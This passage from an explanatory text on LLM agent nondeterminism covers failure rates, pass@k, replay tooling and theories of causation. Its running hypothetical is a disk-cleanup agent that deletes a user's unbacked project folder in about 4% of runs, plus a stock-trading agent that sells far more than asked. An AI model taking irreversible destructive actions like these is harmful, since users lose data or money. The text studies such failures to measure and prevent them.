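The operator restored the disk before each run, which often isn't possible in a real investigation. On a live machine, other programs write files while the agent works, so the list of the largest folders can change between two runs. A web search can return different pages an hour later. Timing alone can also change a tool's result. If the harness stops any command after 30 seconds, the agent sees the folder sizes when listing them takes 20 seconds on a quiet machine. If the machine is busy and the listing takes 35 seconds, the agent gets an error and has to decide what to do without the list.

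This variation belongs to the environment's factor, $q$, in the formula for the probability of a trajectory. The operator can remove much of it by running the agent in a restored copy of the environment with no network connection. She can't restore a website or another company's database to its earlier state, but she can arrange in advance to record their responses.

Agents may also carry information from one session to the next. Suppose the agent reads its saved notes at the start of each run, and at the end of run 36 it saves the note "Project folder unused since August, probably safe to remove." If the notes are on the disk, restoring the disk removes them. If the provider keeps them in the user's account, they remain after the restore, and run 37 starts with a different context from run 36 even though the operator typed the same request. One bad note can then cause a streak of failures,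 because every later run reads it.

### How one word changes a run

Even without tools, a small difference between runs grows. Thinking Machines Lab's 1,000 answers about Feynman were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the next token, 992 gave his birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City". After 1,000 tokens, the most common version appeared only 78 times. Two answers picked at random would have matched less than 8% of the time.

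Both birthplaces are correct, and the rest of the biography could be much the same in the 8 odd answers. An agent's words, however, also determine what it reads next. In a variant of the disk example, a near-tie in step two leads the model to write "I'll look for the oldest folders" in one run and "the largest folders" in another. In the first run, the command returns dates, and the project folder tops the list because nobody has opened it for weeks. In the second, the command returns sizes, and the model sees a 40-gigabyte cache that the machine can download again. After that, the model is working from different facts in each run.

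Longer runs are more likely to diverge because each step is another chance to do so. If each step had a 5% chance of departing from a reference run, only about 8% of 50-step runs would match it to the end.

Runs can diverge and still reach the same result. Mandl, Mandl and Häusl (2026), in *LLM Non-Determinism in Deterministic Processes*, cite two studies in which repeated agent runs took different paths early on without necessarily reaching different results. They suggest comparing runs by the properties that later work depends on. For a change to a program, these might be its tested behavior, the interfaces it affects and the new software it requires. By this standard, a run that looks at dates before clearing the cache is equivalent to one that looks at sizes before clearing it. Runs that diverge can become equivalent again only while their actions are reversible. If an agent deletes a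 folder that has no backup, no later step can make its run equivalent to those that kept the folder.

### Determinism and stability

An agent is deterministic if the same input always gives the same outcome, and stable if small, irrelevant changes to the input don't change the outcome. Suppose the model in the disk example assigns a probability of 51% to clearing the cache and 49% to deleting the project folder. If the operator uses temperature 0, batch-invariant kernels and a restored disk, all 100 runs clear the cache. Then a user types the same request with an extra space at the end. The space changes the tokens the model reads, which shifts the probabilities by two points, and every run with that request deletes the project folder.

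Yuan and colleagues' main experiment shows that small numerical differences can change a model's results. They ran the same prompts at temperature 0 on 12 combinations of GPU type, number of GPUs and batch size, so that only the arithmetic changed. One model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, writes a long chain of reasoning before it answers. Its accuracy on AIME'24, a set of competition mathematics problems, had a standard deviation of 9 percentage points across the 12 combinations. The standard deviation was under 2 points for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which answers without such a chain.

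The 9-point figure somewhat overstates the effect, because AIME'24 has only 30 problems, so 9 points is about three problems. On a set of 500 problems, the same reasoning model's accuracy varied by about 1 point, but the length of its answers varied more, with an average standard deviation of more than 2,700 tokens. An extra space in the prompt is usually a larger disturbance than a change in rounding, because it changes the model's input directly.

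Calculating in FP32 removed nearly all of this variation, and Yuan and colleagues recommend it for anyone who reports a single run at temperature 0. But higher precision shrinks only the rounding errors, not the number of near-ties between tokens, so rewording a prompt can change which token the model picks just as easily as before.

Two deterministic systems can also disagree. In Xin and colleagues' mathematics test, SGLang's deterministic mode and Detent each produced text that stayed the same between the two heavier loads, but the two systems add numbers in different orders. With the smaller Qwen model, SGLang answered 93.63% of the problems correctly and Detent 94.16%, so at least 7 of the 1,319 problems came out right on one system and wrong on the other. The difference is too small to show that either system is better, but the result on those problems depended on the choice of kernel.

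Running one prompt 100 times gives the operator some idea of how often a nondeterministic agent fails. A deterministic agent would repeat the same run 100 times, so she has to vary the prompt or the files to learn how often it fails. If it deletes the project folder for 4 out of every 100 reasonable wordings of the request, users will still lose folders at about the same rate as before it was made deterministic.

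An engineer can now repeat the failure as often as she likes and search for the smallest change that prevents it, but what she finds may not help much. In Tyler, once Hager and AECL knew that quick edits triggered the overdose, they knew which other treatments were dangerous and were able to find the faulty check in the code. An engineer who learns that an extra space triggers a deletion still doesn't know which other requests will do the same, and removing the space repairs only that one request.

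## Failure as a rate over many runs

An agent's failure rate is the probability that a run fails, given a specific agent, task and environment. The operator in the full-disk example can't know whether the next run will delete the project folder, but she can count how many runs do. Her 4 failures in 100 runs give an estimate of 4%. The 95% confidence interval (by Wilson's formula, a common choice for small counts) is 1.6% to 9.8%, so the true rate could easily be half or twice her estimate.

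### pass@k and pass^k

People who test agents usually report successes, and they use two similar-looking measures for repeated runs. The probability that at least one of $k$ runs succeeds is pass@k, and the probability that all $k$ succeed is pass^k. If each run fails with probability $p$, regardless of what happened in the others, then

$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - p^k \qquad\qquad \text{pass}^{\wedge}k = (1-p)^k$$

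For a single run, pass@$k$ and pass^$k$ both equal the success rate, but the gap between them widens quickly as $k$ grows. An agent that fails half the time has a pass@5 of 97% and a pass^5 of 3%. For the disk agent, pass@10 is almost 100% and pass^10 is 66%.

A high pass@k is useful to someone who can check the results before using them, such as a programmer who asks for five versions of a function, tests them all and keeps one that works. But an operator who sends the disk agent to five machines needs all five runs to succeed, which happens 82% of the time. When a failed run does permanent damage, pass@k is close to meaningless, because a later successful run does not restore a folder the agent has already deleted.

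In *SaaS-Bench*, Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) gave agents 106 long office tasks in 23 business applications and restored the applications to the same state before each run. For four models, they report that "pass@3" was about 8 points higher than "pass@1". Despite its name, their "pass@3" is the average of the best partial score in three attempts, not the probability that at least one of three attempts finishes the task. The gap still shows that the same agent got noticeably further on some attempts than on others.

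The formulas also assume that runs are independent, but Gupta (2025) warns in *ReliabilityBench* that they often aren't. When failures come in streaks, as they can after an agent saves a bad note, multiplying probabilities gives the wrong answer.

Shi and colleagues apply the same multiplication to the parts of a single run. If a task requires 12 correct results and the agent gets each one right 95% of the time, it gets all 12 right only 54% of the time. They use this to explain why the best model, Claude Opus 4.7, earned 43.9% of the available credit but fully completed only 3.8% of the tasks. But failures within a run can be linked. In one of their own cases, an agent created a customer record under a person's name instead of the company's, and four later checks failed as a result. When failures cluster like this, more runs finish with no failures than the multiplication predicts.

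### How many runs it takes to see a failure

Suppose a user reports that the agent deleted her project folder, and an engineer reruns the task ten times. All ten runs will be clean with probability $0.96^{10}$, or about 66%. Two engineers out of three would find nothing wrong, although the report is true. For a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure, the engineer needs enough runs, $n$, to bring the probability of an all-clean series down to 5%:

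$$(1-p)^n \le 0.05 \quad\text{, so}\quad n \ge \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-p)}$$

At a failure rate of 4%, that means 74 runs.

By the same formula, she needs 299 runs without a failure to claim with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 1%. An agent with a rate of exactly 1% would complete 299 runs without failing just under 5% of the time, and an agent with a higher rate would do so less often. For low rates, the number of runs needed for 95% confidence is about 3 divided by the rate.

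| Failure rate | Chance that ten reruns are all clean | Runs needed for a 95% chance of a failure |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 11% | 14 |
| 4% | 66% | 74 |
| 1% | 90% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 99% | 2,995 |
| 0.01% | 99.9% | 29,956 |

Running agents this many times is expensive. *ARIA* (Azevedo, Lima and Faria, 2026) describes a system of agents that tests car touchscreen software. On the first pass, one test scenario took 8.4 minutes and cost about $1.62 on average. At that rate, 299 runs of a single scenario would cost about $480 and take 42 hours if run one after another.

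A failure rate of 1 in 10,000 is far too low for most teams to detect in testing. A team that ran the task 1,000 times before release would have a 90% chance of seeing no failures. But if customers then ran the agent 30,000 times a day, it would fail about three times a day. Each affected customer could report a real loss, and an engineer who reran the task ten times for each report would almost certainly see 30 clean runs.

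### Which tasks vary

Sediqin, Dalmia and colleagues (2026), in *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation*, ran Claude Sonnet 4.6 five times on each of 87 tasks from Agents' Last Exam, a collection of long professional assignments that scripts grade as pass, partial or fail. The model passed in 19.3% of the individual runs. It passed 24 tasks at least once and 12 tasks all five times. If it had had the same 19.3% chance of passing every task, it would have passed about 57 at least once and almost certainly none all five times.

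The variation was therefore concentrated in a minority of tasks. Sixty-three tasks never passed, 12 always passed, and 12 passed in some runs but not others. In that last group, about 40% of runs passed. On a scale from 0 to 1, the standard deviation of scores between runs was 0.007 for the typical task and 0.350 for the tasks that changed grade.

An average success rate can hide whether an agent fails occasionally on every task or always on the same ones. An agent that succeeds 80% of the time on every task has the same average as one that always succeeds on 80 tasks out of 100 and never on the other 20. Over five runs, the first agent has only a 33% chance of completing a given task every time, while the second completes the same 80 tasks every time. An engineer can also study the second agent's 20 failures in the usual way, since each one appears on the first rerun, much like Gray's Bohrbugs.

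Khurana (2026), in *Autonomous Data Processing using Meta-Agents*, found a similar split across 100 database questions. He ran the same agent system three times with each of three models, at temperature 0 and with a fixed seed where the service allowed one.

| Model | Passed in each run | Always passed | Always failed | Varied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 56, 51, 50 | 38 | 41 | 21 |
| DeepSeek-3.2 | 60, 60, 64 | 49 | 29 | 22 |
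| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 68, 70, 70 | 65 | 28 | 7 |

The total number of passes can stay the same even when results on individual questions change. DeepSeek passed 60 questions in each of its first two runs, but Khurana's breakdown by question type shows that at least four questions went from pass to fail and at least four others went from fail to pass.

Khurana calls a question deterministic if all three runs agreed, which is too loose a standard. A task with a 4% failure rate would pass three times in a row 88% of the time, so the disk agent would probably have counted as deterministic. The 65 questions that Claude Sonnet 4.5 passed in all three runs may include several that fail one time in twenty. Khurana's figures are good evidence that some questions vary a lot, but three runs are too few to rule out occasional variation in the others.

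Azevedo and colleagues repeated six of their car scenarios five times each. Three gave the same verdict every time, and two each gave the correct verdict four times and stopped with an error once. The sixth, which involved finding a Wi-Fi setting deep in the menus, gave one correct verdict, two false reports of a defect and two errors. Results generally varied most in the scenarios with the most steps, but six scenarios are too few to establish a pattern.

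### The estimates vary too

Five runs per task are enough to show that results vary, but not to say precisely how much. Sediqin and colleagues ran a second campaign with the same Claude model on 50 of the original 87 tasks. In the first campaign, 25.3% of the tasks had changed grade at least once in five runs. In the second, 46.0% did, which is 23 tasks instead of the 13 or so expected from the first campaign's rate. That gap is large for chance alone. Sediqin and colleagues treat the verdict on a task as itself a sample. A change by the provider between the campaigns could also have contributed, but they give no evidence of one.

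Of the same 50 tasks, the share that changed grade ranged from 18% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 46% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Newer models were not always more consistent. The share was 22% for Claude Opus 5 and 38% for its successor, Opus 5.5. But on Terminal-Bench, a set of 66 command-line tasks with pass-or-fail tests, Opus 5.5 varied less than Opus 5. Those runs came from a public leaderboard, so Sediqin and colleagues did not control the harness or the settings.

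The Terminal-Bench results also show how much a single pass can overstate an agent's reliability. Sediqin and colleagues treated the earliest of five runs as official. Across five models, the official run passed 180 times, and in 68 of those cases at least one of the other four runs failed. For Claude Fable 5.1, this happened in 21 of 43 passes.

### Which differences matter

Runs can differ in many ways that have no effect on the result. In *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?*, Yagubyan (2026) ran six models from 2024 and 2025 on 19 tasks, such as looking up a contact or scheduling a meeting, with ten runs of each task per model. The simulated tools always returned the same output for the same input, so any variation came from the models.

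Across all pairs of runs, the order in which an agent called its tools was fairly stable, with an average similarity of 0.87, where 1 means identical. The arguments it gave those tools, such as search terms and dates, had an average similarity of 0.69. The closing messages were word-for-word identical less than 5% of the time. Of the pairs that diverged, 60% did so within the first two steps.

Yagubyan then checked whether consistency predicted success. Where the tool order was stable, 90.2% of runs were correct, compared with 61.2% where it was not. Similarity in the arguments made no significant difference. He concludes that developers can use the stability of the tool order as a warning sign without knowing the right answer.

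Part of this link comes from how Yagubyan graded the runs. He counted a run as correct only if the agent had used every required tool, so skipping one lowered both the correctness score and the similarity score. His method would also miss the failure in the disk example, because the tool order is identical in all 100 runs and only one argument, the folder name, differs. Variation in arguments may be harmless on average, as he found, and still cause the one run that does serious damage.

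### Accuracy and consistency

In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested 15 models released over 24 months on two benchmarks, and found that agents had become much more accurate but only slightly more reliable. They measured reliability separately from accuracy, as the average of consistency between identical runs, robustness to changed conditions, and predictability (how well an agent's stated confidence predicts its success). They name consistency and predictability as the areas that most need research.

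One of their measures of consistency asks whether repeated runs of a task have the same outcome. For a task with success rate $s$, the score is

$$C = (2s - 1)^2$$

and the overall score is the average over all tasks. An agent that succeeds half the time scores 0, and one that always succeeds scores 1. So does one that always fails. The disk agent, at 96%, scores 0.85, but it would score a perfect 1 if it deleted the project folder every time.

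This consistency measure is not quite independent of accuracy, although Rabanser and colleagues describe their measures that way. If a new model raises the success rate on a hard task from 0% to 50%, its consistency on that task falls from 1 to 0. If a later model raises the success rate to 100%, consistency rises again. Some of the observed lag could therefore come from agents that have started to succeed at tasks they used to fail every time. This would not explain a lag in the other parts of the reliability score.

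Rabanser and colleagues leave harmful actions out of that score. Their safety score is 1 minus the probability that an agent breaks a rule times the average severity of the violation, with the worst violations weighted at 1. If deleting the project folder counts as the worst kind, the disk agent scores 0.96, which looks excellent. They argue that averaging this figure with the others would hide rare disasters, so they treat any decline in safety separately. Their example is an agent that behaves safely 99% of the time and causes catastrophic harm the other 1%.

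### What a rate applies to

The disk agent's 4% applies to one request on one disk, with one model in one harness. A company that runs it on thousands of machines will measure an average over many different disks:

$$\bar p = \sum_x w_x\, p_x$$

where $w_x$ is the share of runs that take place in situation $x$ and $p_x$ is the failure rate in that situation. An average of 4% could mean that every user faces a 4% risk. It could also mean that one machine in ten has a large, rarely opened project folder, that the agent deletes it 40% of the time on those machines, and that it never deletes anything important on the rest. The company would see the same number of complaints in both cases. An engineer who tried to reproduce the failure would need 74 runs in the first case, but on one of the vulnerable machines she would need only 6.

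Gupta measured how much the wording of a request affects an agent's success rate. He gave agents 20 tasks in areas such as travel booking and customer support, then repeated them with synonyms, rephrased instructions, irrelevant details and corrections partway through. Gemini 2.0 Flash was correct in 96.9% of runs with the original requests and 88.1% with the most heavily altered ones, or 5 and 19 failures in 160 runs each. The study was small, the model is now old, and some of the altered requests were probably harder as well as differently worded. Still, a team that tested only the original wording would have underestimated the failure rate on the most heavily altered requests almost fourfold.

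Test conditions can also make a failure rate higher than the one users will face. Suppose the released version of a disk agent asks the user to confirm before it deletes a folder. A safety team switches that step off and fills a test disk with large, neglected project folders, and the agent deletes one of them in 30 out of 100 runs. The 30% rate applies to that disk without the confirmation step, and can't be used to estimate the rate for the released product in ordinary use.

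### Forecasting failures too rare to count

When a failure is too rare to observe directly, a tester can sometimes estimate its rate by splitting it into stages. Suppose the disk agent deletes the project folder in 1 run out of 10,000, and that it always writes beforehand that the folder looks unused. It writes this in 1 run out of 100, and in 1 out of 100 of those it goes on to delete the folder:

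$$P(\text{deletion}) = P(\text{remark}) \times P(\text{deletion} \mid \text{remark}) = 0.01 \times 0.01 = 0.0001$$

To see about ten deletions, the tester would normally need 100,000 runs. Instead, she can make 1,000 runs and find about ten that contain the remark. She then resamples each of those ten 100 times from the remark onward. Those 1,000 continuations should contain about ten deletions, so she needs only 1,000 full runs and 1,000 partial ones.

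This works only if she has identified the right intermediate stage. If the agent sometimes deletes the folder without making the remark first, she will miss those failures and her estimate will be too low. Her ten starting points are also a small sample, so one that leads to a deletion far more often than the others can dominate the result.

Another approach uses the differences between requests. A tester estimates how likely the agent is to do something harmful on each of 1,000 requests. If she has access to the model's token probabilities, she can calculate the probability of a particular harmful command directly, without waiting for the model to produce it. Most of the probabilities will be tiny, and she looks at how the largest one grows as she adds requests. Suppose the largest is typically 1 in a million among 10 requests, 1 in 100,000 among 100, and 1 in 10,000 among 1,000. If the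 pattern continues, the riskiest of 100,000 different requests to a service should have a failure rate of about 1 in 100.

Engineers use the same kind of mathematics, called extreme value theory, to estimate the height of a once-in-a-century flood from a few decades of river levels. It assumes that the future resembles the sample and that the extremes continue to follow the pattern seen so far. For an agent, the first assumption means that users send the same kinds of requests as the tester did, and that the model, the harness and the tools stay the same. The pattern must eventually break down, because no probability can exceed 1.

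An agent can cause the same damage in many ways, so the probability of one command in one context is not the failure rate of a whole run. To calculate that probability, a tester has to specify the harmful command in advance. If she chooses the command that deletes the project folder, her calculation misses runs in which the agent moves the folder to a temporary directory that the machine clears overnight.

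## Recording and replaying a failed run

An engineer who can't reproduce a failure can still study it if a tool recorded the run. Programmers developed this approach for parallel programs, which can take different paths on the same input. *Execution replay and debugging* (Ronsse, De Bosschere and Chassin de Kergommeaux, 2000) describes its two phases. In the record phase, a tool saves whatever could differ between runs. In the replay phase, it uses that trace to force the program down the same path, as often as the programmer likes. The programmer can then pause and inspect the program without making the failure disappear.

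Replaying a failed run works only if the tool was already recording when the failure happened. Ronsse and colleagues therefore want recording to add so little overhead that it can be left on all the time, even in released software.

### Store the inputs, recompute the rest

A recorder can leave out anything the program will recompute during replay. Processors are mostly deterministic, as O'Callahan, Jones and colleagues point out in *Engineering Record And Replay For Deployability* (2017), so a program given the same starting memory and inputs will repeat the same computation. Their debugger, rr, records what comes from outside the program, mainly what the operating system returns when the program requests something such as the time or the contents of a file. It also runs one thread at a time and records when it switches between them, so a race condition has the same outcome in every replay.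 For programs that use little parallelism, recording and replaying each took less than twice the normal running time.

During a replay, rr doesn't open files or write to the disk. When the program requests a file, rr copies the recorded result into the program's memory and lets it continue. Ronsse and colleagues explain that such inputs must be stored because the programmer can't repeat the outside events that produced them.

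A computer can execute an agent's harness again, but a repeated call to a hosted model may return a different output. *Causal Agent Replay* (2026) treats the model call as the one nondeterministic input that engineers can't eliminate, so it records the call's output.

### Replaying run 37

Suppose a recorder had saved every request that the harness sent to the model and the tools in run 37, and every response. To replay the run, the engineer starts the same version of the harness with the same task and settings. When the harness sends its first prompt, the replay software intercepts it, compares it with the first recorded request and, if they match, returns the recorded output. That output contains a command to check how full the disk is. The software intercepts the command too and returns the recorded result. The replay continues this way until the closing message, without calling the model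 or changing any files. If the engineer wants to watch the folder disappear, she can let the commands run on a copy of the disk.

The software has to compare requests because a stored answer makes sense only as a reply to the same question. The model's outputs are fixed in a full replay, so a mismatch means that the code, the settings or the environment has changed. SymTrace, the system used in *Repair or Resample?*, ends the replay when it finds a mismatch. NovaFabric, an open-source recorder described in the technical report of the same name (Seyedkazemi Ardebili, 2026), also reports a failure if any recorded response is unused, which can happen if the harness skipped a step. Its permissive mode only warns about mismatches. In that mode, unsupported types of model call go to the real provider, so the engineer ends up studying a mixture of the old run and a new one.

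| What to record | Example | What can happen without it |
|---|---|---|
| Model outputs | The command to delete the project folder | The model decides again and probably clears the cache |
| Tool results | The list of folder sizes | The tool runs again on a disk that has since changed |
| Other inputs | The time, random numbers, messages from the user | Code that depends on them does something else |
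| Order of events | Which of two simultaneous searches finished first | The results enter the context in a different order |
| Initial state | The files and saved notes at the start | Commands act on the wrong files |
| Configuration | Model version, instructions, tool definitions, harness version | Requests no longer match the record |

*Replayable Financial Agents* (2026) recommends recording both the configuration settings the operator requested and the settings the software sent. In the Agno bug, comparing the two would have shown that the temperature of 0 never reached the provider.

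A replay that lacks recorded tool results can fail to finish, even when it has every model response. In September 2026, Seyedkazemi Ardebili reported that NovaFabric had served every model response from the record in all ten test scenarios. Only 2 of 10 workloads that used tools ran to completion, because that version didn't substitute recorded tool results. Later releases can substitute some of them, but he has not repeated the evaluation.

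A replay with a missing item can also run to the end and look correct. In *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026) saved snapshots of 24 states in a simulated environment where tools sometimes fail at random, using a fixed script in place of the model. The snapshots left out the run's position in its random number sequence. When they restored the snapshots with the original seed, the continuation differed from the original run in 9 of the 24 states with a 5% tool failure rate, and in 20 with a 20% rate.

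Five copies restored from the same snapshot still always agreed with each other, because they all started from the same wrong place in the sequence. Repeating the replay would therefore not have revealed the problem. Checking only the outcome would not have revealed it either, because the final grade was the same every time. Once Pakhomov and Nijkamp saved and restored the position in the sequence, all 24 states matched the original run.

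### Testing new code against an old run

A full replay repeats the failure, but an engineer usually wants to know whether a change to the code would have prevented it. Chawla and Koul (2026), in *Chronicle*, describe a tool for testing this. Developers mark the functions where the agent calls the model, calls a tool or chooses its next step, and Chronicle records each function's inputs and outputs. An engineer can then choose which of these functions to run live with new code, while Chronicle uses the recorded outputs for the rest. Chawla and Koul call this cut-point replay.

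Their 2026 talk *Your Agent Failed in Prod. Good Luck Reproducing It* demonstrates this with a stock order. A user asks an agent to sell $1,000 worth of shares that cost $190 each. The model puts 1,000 in the field for the number of shares, and the agent sells $190,000 worth. The broker's system accepts the order as normal, so nothing raises an alarm. The engineer adds a limit on the value of an order and replays the run to test the fix. Chronicle returns the model's mistaken order from the record, the new version of the tool receives it, and the test passes if the tool refuses the order.

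Chawla and Koul tested Chronicle on six small incidents of this kind, including an oversized refund and the deletion of a production file. For each incident, they tested the original code, a version with a guard and a version with a harmless edit. In all six, the original code failed the cut-point tests and the other two versions passed. All three versions failed the tests that replayed every step from the record, because those tests returned the old tool result regardless of what the new code would have done.

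They then generated 192 variants of the guards, each with one small change, such as replacing "greater than" with "greater than or equal to". The cut-point tests caught 51 of them, including every variant that let the recorded unsafe action through. The tests missed 31 variants that altered details such as a status label but still blocked the action. The remaining 110 made no difference to the recorded case, so no test built from these recordings could have caught them.

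The 110 uncaught variants show how little a test based on one incident covers. Suppose the new limit in the stock example is $10,000. It blocks the $190,000 sale, and the test passes. But if another user asks to sell $50 worth of shares and the agent sells 50 shares instead, the $9,500 order goes through.

Chawla and Koul wrote the incidents, guards and tests together and used simulated models, so their results show that the mechanism works but not how many real failures it would catch. Chronicle checks only how many times each named step occurs, so it can miss a change in their order. It doesn't record parallel tool calls, and if a marked function reads hidden state, such as a database that has changed since the recording, the replay may not match the original run.

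### How close a replay has to be

Whether a replay counts as faithful depends on what the engineer compares. In *Replay Fidelity in LLM Agent Evaluation*, Liu and Lu (2026) tested three standards on AppWorld, a simulated set of phone and web apps that agents operate by writing code. They took all 71 failed runs from an archive of 147 by a GPT-4o-based agent and reran the recorded code in fresh copies of AppWorld, without calling a model.

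They replayed each run twice under each of two settings, for a total of 284 replays. The first setting used the declared random seed. The second also reset the random number generator before every interaction. A run counted as a match under a setting only if both replays matched.

| What had to match | Declared seed only | Generator reset each time |
|---|---|---|
| Printed text, database and task checker | 42 of 71 | 68 of 71 |
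| Database and task checker | 66 of 71 | 70 of 71 |
| Task checker only | 70 of 71 | 70 of 71 |

When replayed with only the declared seed, 29 runs failed the strictest standard. In 25 of these, the printed text differed in the expiry details of login tokens. Liu and Lu let the code continue past the mismatch, and 24 of the 25 reached the original database state and verdict. They could not finish replaying the other one within their time limits. The remaining 4 of the 29 runs reproduced the original text and verdict but left different data in the phone app.

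The task checker is the weakest of the three standards. It tests whether the agent did what the task required, so it can miss changes to anything else. In the full-disk example, a checker that only measured free space would return the same result whether the agent deleted the cache or the project folder.

Even a replay that meets all three standards can be wrong in ways that affect later commands. One of the 42 runs matched on every check under both settings, so Liu and Lu added the same new commands to the end of each version. The commands logged out of the current session, then tried to add a playlist using a login token from earlier in the run. In one version, the two sessions had different tokens, and the app added the playlist. In the other, the sessions shared a token, so logging out cancelled it and the app refused the request.

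An engineer who only wants to know what run 37 deleted can ignore differences in the wording of a token's expiry date. If she wants the model to continue live from the middle of the run, the replay must match the original more closely, because the model will read the text and the tools will depend on hidden state. Liu and Lu studied one agent on one old version of AppWorld, so their match rates may not apply elsewhere.

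### Why a replay doesn't reproduce the decision

An engineer can learn from a replay of run 37 which command the model requested, what it had read beforehand, and how the harness handled the request, which is enough to find some faults. Suppose that in another run the model correctly asked to delete `/home/ann lee/cache`, but the harness removed the quotation marks around the path and deleted `/home/ann`. In every replay, the harness would receive the same correct request and build the same wrong command. The engineer could find the fault, repair it and check the repair with a cut-point replay, as with an ordinary program.

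In run 37, the harness did what the model asked. Replaying the run amounts to setting every $p$ to 1 in the formula for the probability of a trajectory, so it can't show how often the model would make the same choice. It also can't explain the choice, because even if the record contains the line of reasoning about an unused folder, replaying that line doesn't show whether the model would have chosen differently without it.

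Documentation for workflow software sometimes blurs this difference. DBOS's *Observability & Reproducibility* describes a system that saves an agent's progress after each step, so an engineer can restore the state before a failed step and run that step again. DBOS presents this as a way to reproduce the failure. That is accurate if the step is ordinary code, such as a function that rejects badly formatted data. If the step is a model call, running it again resamples the model, which may produce a different output.

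### What deterministic inference would add

Engineers could also make the model itself repeatable, which would let them re-execute the decision. *Causal Agent Replay* reports that a local model handling one request at a time with a fixed seed replays exactly, and batch-invariant serving can extend this to busy servers. Chawla and Koul argue in their talk that this is the wrong goal because debugging requires only a recording of the run.

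They are right about debugging the code around the model, but repeatable inference would let the engineer confirm that the recorded context, model and settings produce the recorded command, which a stored output can't prove. With an open model, she could also examine the internal calculations that led to the command. And she could change one sentence in the context and rerun the model with the same random numbers to see what it outputs.

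That last comparison is easy to misread. Suppose the software draws a number between 0 and 1, and the model picks the project folder if the number is above 0.96. In run 37 the number was 0.97. The engineer removes a sentence from the instructions, which lowers the probability of choosing the project folder from 4% to 2% and raises the threshold to 0.98. With the same draw of 0.97, the model now picks the cache. The failure no longer appears in the replay, but it would still occur in 2% of new runs. She would have to repeat the step with many different seeds to see that.

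Customers of hosted models usually can't repeat a decision exactly. For them, Pakhomov and Nijkamp propose a statistical standard, under which runs continued from the restored state should give nearly the same spread of results as runs continued from the original state.

### Side effects, storage, privacy and retired models

A replay that takes every result from the recording is harmless, but one that runs some tools live could send an email or a payment a second time. NovaFabric sorts live calls by what they might change and blocks any that could write data or affect outside systems unless the operator has allowed that category. Chawla and Koul advise running destructive tools in a sandbox.

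A recording of requests and responses also cannot restore what the agent destroyed. To execute run 37's commands again, the engineer needs the disk as it was at the start of the run. If the operator had saved a full copy of the disk, the project folder would have had a backup and the deletion would have done little harm. So when a run causes permanent damage, often nobody can restore its initial state.

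Engineers disagree about how burdensome storage is. *Lightweight Record-and-Replay for Intermittent Tests Failures* (2019) describes rr's logs as quite large, while O'Callahan and colleagues say that storage has not worried their users. In their tests, rr wrote between 0.08 and 19 megabytes per second, or roughly 0.3 to 69 gigabytes an hour, not counting copies of files. The text of an agent's run takes much less space if the recorder avoids repetition. If each of 100 steps adds 2,000 tokens to the context, saving the full context at every step stores about 10 million tokens, while saving only the additions stores 200,000.

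Recordings also contain whatever the agent read, which can include passwords and personal data. Chronicle removes secrets before saving a recording, but removing too much can make a replay impossible. At its lower recording levels, NovaFabric stores only a digital fingerprint of some tool results. An auditor can use the fingerprint to check a copy of the result kept elsewhere, but the software can't feed the fingerprint back to the harness in place of the result. In NovaFabric, a legal hold on records for an investigation also blocks requests to erase personal data from them.

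A complete recording can still be replayed years after the provider withdraws the model, because a full replay never calls the model. An engineer could still test a new guard against the command recorded in run 37, but she could no longer find out how often that model would have chosen the project folder. Seyedkazemi Ardebili points out that providers' models change over time, so running the agent again later is a new experiment.

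## What counts as the cause when the failure was a matter of chance

A replay of run 37 shows an engineer what the agent did, but not why it chose the project folder. One difficulty is that "Why did the agent delete it?" can mean different things. She may be asking what caused the deletion in run 37, why this agent deletes the folder in about 4 runs out of 100, or why it deleted the folder in run 37 but cleared the cache in run 38, which had the same disk, prompt and settings.

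A single-case cause brought about the failure in one particular run, while a general cause makes an agent fail at the rate it does in a type of situation. Davidson (1967), in *Causal Relations*, gives the example of a man named Smith who dies after his foot slips on a ladder. We can still say that this slip killed Smith, even though slipping on a ladder doesn't always kill people.

An engineer can look for general causes by comparing rates. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the basic idea as a first attempt at a theory, in which $A$ causes $B$ if it makes $B$ more probable:

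$$P(B \mid A) > P(B \mid \text{not } A)$$

Suppose the agent's folder listing shows when someone last opened each folder. The agent deletes the project folder in 4% of runs with these dates, and in 1% of runs when the operator removes them. The dates are then a general cause of the deletions. But they may have had nothing to do with the deletion in run 37, since the agent sometimes deletes the folder without them.

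### Causes that don't guarantee their effects

Anscombe (1971) argues in *Causality and Determination* that a cause need not produce its effect every time, and that philosophers from Aristotle onward were wrong to think it must. If it had to, nothing the operator set up could have caused the deletion in run 37, because the same setup led to 96 harmless runs. For Anscombe, causality consists in an effect's coming from its cause, whether or not it had to. Someone who falls ill after a single contact with a sick person presumably caught the disease from that contact, even though a doctor asked beforehand could have said only that it might happen.

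Anscombe's other example is close to a recorded run. A ball drops through a crowded apparatus, hits edges and other balls, and lands in one of several pipes. Nobody could have calculated which pipe, but someone with a slow-motion film can identify the impact that produced each stage of the journey. In the same way, an engineer can trace the deletion in run 37 back to the line that named the project folder, and that line back to the folder listing, without claiming that the listing always leads there. But Anscombe doesn't give the engineer a way to test a suspected link. The instruction, the permissions and the model also contributed to the deletion, and they all played a part in the other 99 runs too.

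Lewis (1986) proposes in *Postscripts to "Causation"* that one event is a cause of another if both happened and the second would have been much less probable without the first. In his example, someone connects a bomb to a randomizer. If the bomb goes off, connecting it caused the explosion, however low that person set the probability. "Much less" means smaller by a large factor, so raising a chance from 0.1% to 1% counts as much as raising it from 10% to 100%.

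By this test, the operator's decision to let the agent delete folders with no backup was a cause of the deletion in run 37, because it raised the chance of deletion from zero to 4%. The line naming the project folder was also a cause. Lewis measures the chance immediately after the suspected cause, and once the model had written that line, the chance of deletion was close to 100%.

A single-case cause can lower the overall chance of its effect. Lewis describes a switch that turns off a reliable mechanism and turns on an unreliable one, which then happens to work. Throwing the switch made the result less likely but still caused it, because it started the process that produced the result. Suppose a team replaces an agent that deletes project folders 10% of the time with one that does so 4% of the time, and the new agent deletes a customer's folder. The replacement was a cause of that loss,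 but it was still a good decision, and a team that only asks what caused the incident might reverse it.

### Explaining an improbable event

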